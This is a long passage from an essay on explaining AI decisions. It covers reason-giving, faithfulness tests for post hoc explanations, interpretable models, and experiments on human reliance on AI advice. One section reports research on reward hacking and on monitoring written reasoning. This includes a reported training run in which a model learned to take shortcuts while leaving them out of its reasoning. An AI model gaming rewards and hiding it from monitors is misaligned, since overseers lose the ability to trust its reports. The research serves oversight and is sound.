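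### Does having to write reasons change the decision?

Expecting to give reasons might improve a decision by making someone think harder, even if the reasons they give are unreliable. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) tested one possible effect in four preregistered experiments, which compared decisions made with and without a requirement to give reasons. The experiments concerned what the paper calls hard cases, where applying the legal rule would seem unjust. For example, a tenant might lose her claim because she filed it a day late while she was in hospital.

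*Judicial Decision Making*, a summary of Katz's research, reports that judges who write reasons tend to keep more closely to legal rules and rely less on their sense of what is fair in the case. Giving reasons therefore affects the decision, but people will disagree about whether it improves it. The tenant would do better before a judge who did not have to write reasons, but a landlord who had relied on the deadline would prefer one who did.

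This finding is compatible with Spamann and Klöhn's. The irrelevant characteristics still seem to have influenced their judges, even though those judges also wrote reasons. A duty to write reasons may push judges towards a rule when the rule is clear, but do less when the law allows either result, because a judge can then write a respectable opinion for both.

Requiring reasons seems to have much less effect on language models than on people. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared lay people and legal professionals, including judges, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored considerations of justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. Asking them for reasons made little difference in either case. Developers have since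 replaced all three models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result supports Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' point that a requirement to give reasons may not discipline a machine at all, even if it disciplines a person.

### When to trust a judgement that nobody can explain

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, conclude from a review of the research that judges rely heavily on intuition. This would be less worrying if their intuitions were good, as some experts' are. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how they knew.

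Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes among firefighters and others, agreed that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people without real skill can feel just as sure.

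The nurses met both conditions, since sick babies show signs and test results arrive soon afterwards. A loan officer does not get that kind of feedback. Borrowers may default years later, after the officer has changed jobs, and nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A judge rarely learns what would have happened under a different sentence. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, there is more reason to ask loan officers and judges to explain themselves than to ask the nurses, even though the nurses' decisions are more urgent and no less important.

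Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that experts are a better comparison for opaque AI than ordinary reasoners. Patients can reasonably rely on a specialist's reasoning even though they could not fully follow it without something like the specialist's training. People act on hurricane forecasts in the same way, often with their homes and lives at stake. Ross suggests that relying on an opaque system could also be reasonable if there are other ways to establish that it is trustworthy.

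The comparison is weak in one respect. A patient who doubts a specialist can ask another, who will understand the first one's reasoning and may disagree with it, but nobody can check an opaque system's reasoning this way. Such a system is more like the nurses before they could explain how they knew, when colleagues could judge them only by their record. A model also needs good feedback to build such a record, and a lender's model has the same gap in its feedback as the loan officer, because the lender learns only about the people it lent money to.

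### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, defend AI by citing evidence that human decision-making is also opaque. They think critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people who accept human decisions are mistaken to demand more transparency from AI.

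Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, similarly argue that we mind this less than we mind an unexplained algorithm because we wrongly think we understand how people decide. This may explain why attitudes differ, but the difference could still be justified on other grounds.

Zerilli and colleagues want some explanation from AI, and they think it should resemble the reasons people give. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we make sense of behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims to whoever is behaving. A hiring committee tells a candidate that her references were unconvincing, but, as *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes, it never describes what happened in its members' brains. That paper also bases the demand for transparency on people's autonomy.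 An opaque decision can threaten autonomy whether a committee or software makes it, so the same demand applies to both. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, carries a practical argument for keeping the human standard when public agencies use AI. The agency remains fully responsible for the decision, and citizens can question it in ordinary language.

These arguments are persuasive against giving applicants a complete account of a model's inner workings, which hardly any applicant could use. They are a weaker reason to accept explanations that merely sound plausible. If people often give false reasons, that is a defect in human decisions, and reproducing it in a machine has no obvious merit.

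Some philosophers reply to Zerilli and colleagues that people commit themselves to the reasons they give. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience can expect criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week. To avoid this, her later decisions must fit her stated reason, even if it wasn't the real reason for the first one. Follow-up studies of choice blindness partly support this view. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues on political opinions, participants adopted views that the researchers had falsely attributed to them, and often still held those views a week later, especially if they had argued for them. A LIME or SHAP chart has no such effect on the model it describes. If the model relies on ethnicity but the chart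 shows age as the main factor, the model will keep relying on ethnicity until someone changes it.

The reply works best for people who decide many similar cases where others can watch them, as senior judges do. It offers little to the candidate whom the recruiter has already rejected, because a commitment about future decisions cannot make the original reason true. The follow-up studies are also slightly alarming as a defence of human reasoning, since participants went on to hold views that the experimenters had planted. An organisation can also make commitments about its software. A lender can promise never to count a missing foreign credit history as zero, test the model for this, and repair it if it fails. The argument shows that a person must take responsibility for the explanation, but a machine can still calculate the score.

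Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI systems are equally transparent, but says that the parts we cannot see are more dangerous in AI systems. He considers human opacity stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. His most extreme example is that no human decision-maker would turn the universe into paper clips, which some writers fear an AI system might do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. His more ordinary example is that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an opaque system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

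Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. Katz and Zamir found that the three language models varied much less than humans did in their decisions. But he is right that even a consistent system can make unfamiliar mistakes. A lender has some idea what to look for in a prejudiced loan officer, but hardly anyone would think to check whether a system counts a blank field as zero. His argument supports searching systems for unexpected faults more than it supports sending every applicant a longer letter.

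Defenders of a stricter standard for machines also point to malfunctions. If a driverless car swerves because of a technical fault, explaining what it appeared to be trying to do will not help prevent the next crash, and engineers will have to examine its design. People and machines may also differ in their rights. People have a claim to privacy that limits how far others may probe their minds, while a lender's model has no such claim, although the lender may want to protect its trade secrets. The malfunction argument justifies more explanation for engineers, which would benefit loan applicants only indirectly. The privacy argument removes an objection to examining machines closely but gives no reason to do so.

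Scale is a reason to treat algorithms differently from people. *Beyond Explanation* notes that an algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases. If one loan officer misreads blank credit histories, the mistake harms some of that officer's applicants, and another officer may notice it. The same mistake in a model harms every applicant with a blank history, at all of the lender's branches.

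Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017 that AI systems should, for now, meet a similar standard of explanation to people and be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise, a lender could escape its duties by replacing its loan officers with software. The group said the standards might diverge later, because a machine, unlike a person, can store its inputs and calculations exactly.

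A lender that has kept its old model can rerun a refused application with a longer credit history and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision in this way, so it is fair to require this test of the lender but not of the officer.

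## Does a machine's explanation describe what the machine did?

Post hoc explanations of a model's decisions can be wrong, just as people can be wrong about why they chose something, but the model's owner can measure how often. If a lender's refusal letter gives low income as the reason, the lender can rerun the application with a higher income and nothing else changed, and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. This tests the explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the system did.

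### Testing an explanation against the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation as a separate system. The lender's model takes a file $x$ and produces a prediction $\hat{y}$. The explanation is a human-readable rule that produces its own prediction, $\tilde{y}$, from the same file. The local test checks whether the two predictions agree on the applicant's actual file. The counterfactual test checks whether they still agree after small changes to the file. The share of altered files on which they agree is a score for faithfulness.

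Suppose the applicant who scored 0.78 earns 30,000, and a post hoc method produces the rule that every extra 1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score. The lender approves scores above 0.80, so by this rule an income of 33,000 would be enough. But the model does not raise the score for income above 31,000 when an applicant has zero months of credit history, and it has misread this applicant's blank field as zero months.

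| Income in the file | Score by the explanation | Score by the model | Decision by the explanation | Decision by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30,000 (actual) | 0.78 | 0.78 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 31,000 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 33,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Lend | Refuse |
| 35,000 | 0.83 | 0.79 | Lend | Refuse |

The explanation passes the local test perfectly, but it gives the right decision for only two of the four altered files. An applicant who found a better-paid job because of the explanation would be refused again.

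If the tester had stopped at 31,000, the agreement would have been 100 per cent. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the range of changes tested. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect an explanation to hold only for related cases. An explanation about a frail, elderly patient should also fit a similar patient who is less frail, but it need not fit a young cancer patient. For a loan, the range should cover at least the changes an applicant might realistically make.

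A counterfactual explanation describes the model's behaviour more accurately, but only for the change that was tested. If a program reran the model and found that the applicant would have got the loan with 2,000 less debt, that finding holds for as long as the lender keeps using the same model. It does not show whether 1,000 less debt and a slightly higher income would also have been enough.

Testers don't need to see inside the model to run these tests, so a company can allow them without revealing its trade secrets. A tester who suspects that race affected a decision can change only the race in the file and see whether the decision changes. This test will miss a model that has no field for race but infers it from other data, as models can infer age or gender from shopping records. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want organisations to collect sensitive information such as race, for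 testing only, so that they can find the data that stands in for it.

### How an explanation can match the output and still be wrong

An explanation may match a model's predictions in every case and still include features the model does not use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, and only appears to because race correlates with age and criminal history. If so, a rule that includes race could reproduce most of COMPAS's predictions without describing how COMPAS makes them.

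The same thing could happen at the lender. "Short credit history" and "recently arrived in the country" might describe nearly the same applicants, so either explanation would fit the refusals, but a regulator would react to them very differently.

Some explanations are too vague to be wrong. Image classifiers often come with a map of the parts of a picture that mattered most. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because they show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them.

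Different settings can also produce competing explanations. An engineer who uses LIME has to decide how close an altered file must be to the real one to count, how to measure the mismatch between LIME's weighted sum and the model, and how many features the sum may contain. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone does not settle these choices. Two competent engineers could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons for the same refusal.

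Small changes in the file can have a similar effect. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) cites 2018 work by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola showing that nearly identical inputs can receive dramatically different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. One applicant might hear that debt was the problem, while another with the same score who earns 100 more hears that it was credit history. Leonelli considers this unavoidable when a simple rule stands in for a complicated function, which is probably too strong. The lender's model behaves differently on either side of 31,000, so a faithful explanation should change there too. Instability is a good reason to run the counterfactual test, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

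The explanation comes from separate software, which can have faults of its own. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a mistake found during development. The researchers had been reading the wrong part of LIME's output, which reversed every explanation, so features that raised the score appeared to lower it. They now run LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature, and check that LIME gives that feature a positive sign. A lender that skipped this check could send out thousands of letters with the reasons reversed. Rudin argues more generally that anyone who adds an explanation method to an opaque model has two models to troubleshoot.

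### Babic and Cohen's bait and switch

Babic and Cohen accuse promoters of post hoc explanation of a bait and switch. People want the actual reasons for a decision but get a rationale that another model produced afterwards. Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits students based on their undergraduate grade average (out of 4) and entrance test score (out of 180). On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a neural network makes six. The school picks the network, which separates admissions from rejections with a curve. It then explains the network's decisions with a straight line that lies close to the curve for typical applicants.

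For an applicant with a test score of 175, the line is far from the curve. She would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4.

LIME would draw a new line for her, but Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. In their example, two rejected students each get a line that accounts for their own rejection but would have admitted the other student. If the students compare letters, they will find that the school has not applied either rule consistently. Babic and Cohen compare this to someone who turns a man down because he is under six feet tall and a month later is seriously dating a man who is five foot eight.

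This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a curve's slope changes from point to point, and two different straight lines can each be accurate near the student they describe. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect explanations to vary in this way, with payment history deciding one loan and income another. The school misleads its applicants only if it presents a local rule as the general one or doesn't say which applicants it covers.

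Babic and Cohen's comparison with a court clerk, who looks for a pattern in a morning's parole decisions, also understates what LIME does. The clerk can only observe what the judge decided. LIME changes the input and runs the model again, which is closer to sending the same prisoner back before the judge with a diploma. Its evidence, though imperfect, comes from the model's own responses to those changes.

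Their argument that machines should meet a higher standard of sincerity than judges is more persuasive. The law accepts a judge's stated reasons partly because judges may not know their real ones, and it makes no sense to require them to disclose what they don't know. A lender doesn't have this excuse, because it can choose a model whose actual grounds for a decision anyone can read.

### What an interpretable model costs

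Rudin recommends making that choice in every high-stakes decision, for practical reasons as well as because of the problem of faithfulness. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They would see the omission in a short list of rules. Data entry is another problem, because if people get 1 per cent of COMPAS's 130 or more inputs wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

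Rudin argues that when a dataset allows many different models to predict about equally well, at least one of them is often interpretable. Babic and Cohen report a counterargument by Dziugaite and colleagues that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model may be less accurate than the best model overall. Both arguments can be correct because the gap in accuracy may be tiny. The size of the gap for a particular kind of data can only be found by measuring it.

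The usual measure is AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on data in tables. Across 24 real-world datasets, the best opaque model averaged 0.909 and the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, averaged 0.908.

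That is close to a tie, but such a machine's explanation is long. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and some further terms for pairs of features. A person can read any one curve, but following the whole calculation for a file with fifty features would take patience. The paper's own models are more compact, and over all 40 of its datasets they trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 on average. Some accuracy is therefore lost when a model has to be short enough to read through.

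Results on individual datasets vary far more than these averages. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, an opaque model scored only slightly higher than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, at 0.716 to 0.701. On another, the gap was 0.942 to 0.476. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.844 on the second dataset, so an organisation that tries only one simple model may overestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing an interpretable one.

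*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that models that add up separate contributions tend to lose accuracy on data where the effect of one feature depends on several others at once. Interpretable models can also require more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train.

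*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends the combination that Rudin rejects. Its opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable one. The researchers then used the explanations to make predictions, which came close to the opaque model's. They conclude that an organisation can keep the more accurate model, explain it afterwards, and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. This is good evidence about explanations on average, but a small average gap can come from large errors for a few people, and the applicant with the blank credit history may be one of them.

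Babic and Cohen propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models, not a ban on opaque ones. An organisation could overcome the presumption with evidence that an opaque model suits the task better. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept a less accurate model so that the reasons for its decisions are visible. On the figures above, a lender using tables of incomes and debts would typically lose between 0.001 and 0.017 in AUC by choosing an interpretable model. That difference could still be worth a lot of money across a million loans, but the lender should have to show this on its own data.

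### When a language model writes out its reasons

Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice is out of date because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. That is true for reading a letter or summarising a medical history, but a decision tree can still decide a loan from a dozen numbers. Leonelli proposes combining a language model with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and the network would then work out whether the claimant is eligible. He acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of translating ordinary language into the network's variables.

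Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a LIME chart, this text comes from the same model that gives the answer, and the answer can depend on it. The text may still leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a tester could ask a model for recommendations on 100 loan files, then add a line to each file saying that a colleague expects a refusal, and ask again. Suppose that 30 recommendations switch to refusal, beyond the few that would switch between runs anyway, and that the reasoning mentions the colleague in only 10 of those 30. In the other 20, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer, even if it sounds sensible.

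Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good grade without doing the task as its developers intended. They had one language model read the reasoning of a more capable one as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could catch shortcuts far more effectively than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

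Whether a model's explanation describes what it did depends on how developers train it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

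If the 26 per cent means that shortcuts rose from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought it a success.

Training probably discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts because a model that took a shortcut and wrote about it was more likely to be penalised than one that took the same shortcut without mentioning it. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The result comes from one small run that Google did not use for any product. Google gives it as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

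Organisations that use language models for decisions could easily make the same mistake on purpose. A lender might penalise its model during training whenever the written reasons mention an applicant's neighbourhood. The reasons would probably improve, but the model might still use the neighbourhood. To change the decisions, the lender would have to test them directly, for example by changing only the address.

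Models also differ in how well they can control the reasoning they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability. Google released the model before the benchmark existed. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of what a model did when that model is better at shaping its reasoning on request.

### What an imperfect explanation is good for

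An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help people find errors. If a chart suggests that credit history lowered the score, an engineer can open the file and find the misread blank field. If the chart is wrong, the engineer loses an hour. Written reasoning is useful in the same way, because if a shortcut appears in it, developers can investigate that shortcut.

The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence than a warning. Even at the start of Google's run, someone reading the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine. Likewise, a feature chart that doesn't list race doesn't rule out that the model infers race from an address.

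An imperfect explanation also cannot prove why a lender refused a particular person. Rudin argues that if an explanation method is wrong for a tenth of cases, nobody can trust any of its explanations, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. If a lender refused 1,000 people, 100 would get misleading letters. Her conclusion goes slightly too far, because the lender can run the local and counterfactual tests on every file and hold back the letters that fail. But passing these tests shows only that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour over the changes the lender tried. As the COMPAS example shows, it may do so using the wrong features.

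A lender that wants to tell an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan should first make that change in the file and rerun the model that produced the refusal. The result supports a claim about income, but it does not show whether other changes would also have been enough or why the model gives income the weight it does.

If the lender cannot establish even this much, Babic and Cohen's discussion of the parole case suggests a more honest letter. They would have the clerk admit to not knowing why the judge refused parole, and then give the grounds on which the refusal is defensible. A lender that did the same would be offering a justification without an explanation, and the applicant would at least know which they had received.

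## Do explanations help people decide better with AI?

A lender may show its loan officers why the model gave an applicant a score of 0.78, hoping they will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have run dozens of experiments to test this, on tasks from pricing used cars to diagnosing hospital patients. People who see an explanation often follow the advice more, but they rarely get better at noticing when it is wrong. Most exceptions are tasks where the explanation gives people a quick way to check the answer.

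### Two ways to misuse advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers call ignoring good advice under-reliance and following bad advice over-reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that both failures are common because people have trouble telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Average accuracy can hide both failures. Suppose three loan officers each decide the same 100 applications with a model that gives the right advice on 80 of them.

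| | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Officer B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Officer C | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Officer A follows all the model's advice, so all 20 mistakes come from bad advice. Officer B catches every error the model makes but rejects good advice 20 times. Officer C makes some mistakes of each kind. A needs help spotting the model's errors and B needs reasons to trust the model, so an explanation that helps one of them could make the other's decisions worse.

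Average accuracy can also rise when nobody's judgement has improved. For a yes-or-no decision, write $a$ for the share of advice that is right, $f$ for the share of right advice that people follow, and $r$ for the share of wrong advice that they override. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a f + (1-a)\,r.$$

If an explanation makes people follow all advice more often, whether right or wrong, $f$ rises by some amount $d$ and $r$ falls by the same amount. Accuracy then changes by $(2a-1)\,d$, which is a gain whenever the advice is right more than half the time. With the model above, following advice 10 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by 6 points. The officers would seem to have become better judges, although they would only be following advice more often.

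Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Two applicants with identical files may get identical predictions, after which one repays and the other defaults. By the definition above, the officer should have followed the model in one case but not the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer follows the model when it is more likely than the officer to be right. This standard is fairer to an individual officer. In an experiment, though, bad luck should affect every group about equally, so outcomes can still show whether an explanation helped.

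### Early experiments

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measured the two failures separately in an experiment with hotel reviews. Each of 200 participants judged 16 reviews as genuine or fake, then saw the AI system's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words LIME identified as most influential. The researchers chose reviews on which the system was right only half the time, well below its usual accuracy, so that participants would see many errors.

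The highlights reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance about the same. When participants had started with the wrong answer and the advice was right, they switched 38.9 per cent of the time with highlights and 29.6 per cent without. When they had started with the right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 69.5 per cent of the time with highlights and 71.9 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The reduction in under-reliance was modest and on the edge of statistical significance, and final accuracy was 56.3 per cent with highlights and 53.9 per cent without.

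Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, 73.0 per cent of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. A standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw an explanation based on the patient's chest X-ray. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The difference between the biased models with and without explanations was not statistically significant.

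How much effort people make may depend on how good they think the tool is. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this by varying a tool's accuracy, without any explanations. In the study, 181 professional recruiters each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some worked alone. Others had a tool that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate their tool was. Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent tool, followed the advice more often and did worse. The gap in performance was statistically significant on a ten-point score that took the recruiters' confidence into account.

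Dell'Acqua concludes that a very good tool can make people careless. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time on their own, 75.4 per cent with the weaker tool and 74.4 per cent with the better one. If the recruiters with the better tool had always followed it, they would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. They may have been paying less attention, but overriding good advice reduced their accuracy the most. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure.

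### More following, no better detection

Newer experiments use language models, which can explain their advice in fluent prose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. They received advice from a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time, by the standard of three car experts. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second group also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Two more groups saw the same verdicts with written explanations.

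| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points when participants saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. Across both comparisons, participants with explanations followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for those without. They were no better at overriding wrong advice, doing so 37.7 per cent of the time compared with 40.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

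The formula above shows that the gains required little improvement in telling good advice from bad. Between the first row and the last, participants followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often. If they had simply followed all advice, good or bad, 9.6 points more often, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points, close to the actual rise of 5.1. Even the best group scored well below the 75 per cent that participants would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

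When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, seeing the separate verdicts made participants less likely to override wrong advice. They did so 25.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for participants who could not see them. The agreement should not have reassured participants, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they were not independent. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement made no difference to what participants did.

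Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive explanations make people's decisions less accurate. They divided 320 people between two tasks, predicting whether someone earned more than a certain income and predicting whether a pupil would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, accuracy did not change significantly as persuasiveness rose. People followed the predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in the explanation groups came from following wrong predictions.

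The extremely persuasive explanations did not produce more agreement than the neutral ones, and participants took longer to respond to them. An explanation apparently doesn't have to be pushy to make people more compliant, and exaggeration may even put them off. Even if a developer removes all the persuasive language from an explanation, it may still lead people to accept wrong answers, which makes the problem harder to fix.

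When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, following advice more often can make outcomes worse even as accuracy rises. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw everything followed right advice about seven more times per hundred decisions than those who saw only the overall verdict, and wrong advice about two more times. Suppose explanations had the same effect on a loan officer, and all the additional advice the officer followed was to lend. By the lender's figures, seven more good loans would earn 7,000 and two more bad ones would lose 8,000, so the lender would be 1,000 worse off even though the officer's accuracy had improved.

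### Cheaper to check, or only more convincing?

Some explanations help people catch errors. Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a way through, and an AI system's answer is yes. Without an explanation, they must either accept that answer or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws its route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a route.

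*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports maze experiments with 731 participants. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer. All three affected how much people over-relied on the AI. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, and that explanations may often fail because they do not make checking much easier.

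Fok and Weld generalise this to all AI advice, hypothesising that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the system's reasoning matters little for a single decision, because a route through the maze is valid however the system found it. An explanation that does not help with checking can still make the answer more convincing, and then people accept right and wrong answers alike.

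Whether an explanation helps people check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which a person must find the nearest one. A line to one exit proves that a route exists, but not that it is the shortest. They predict this line would not help much, but lines showing the shortest route to each exit would.

To support the hypothesis, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. The perfect fit is suspicious because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they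 decided which explanations allowed verification. Experiments published since then are a fairer test.

As the hypothesis would predict, participants in the used-car experiment followed the advice more when it came with an explanation, but caught no more of its errors. An explanation that mentions low mileage and clean paintwork gives reasons to think a price is fair, but does not show what similar cars have sold for. Explanations of the income and exam predictions have the same limitation, since nobody can confirm from a pupil's study habits that the pupil passed.

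### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared forms of support on two tasks. The first was a visual puzzle in which students had to work out which pattern of shapes completed a grid. In a study of 27 students, accuracy was 37.0 per cent before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8 per cent after they saw it, and 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without making them more accurate.

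A larger study of the same puzzles compared five groups of 20 students. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right, while those with AI support got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences between the forms of support. Students given a language model's explanation corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those shown the AI's probability for each possible answer, but the variation between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

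The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions. Here, explanations made a large difference.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
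| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. More blind following cannot explain this, because it would have reduced the share of errors they corrected. These students were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. However, each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for error correction. At least one of the two is probably a copying mistake, so the gain in error correction is less certain than the gain in accuracy.

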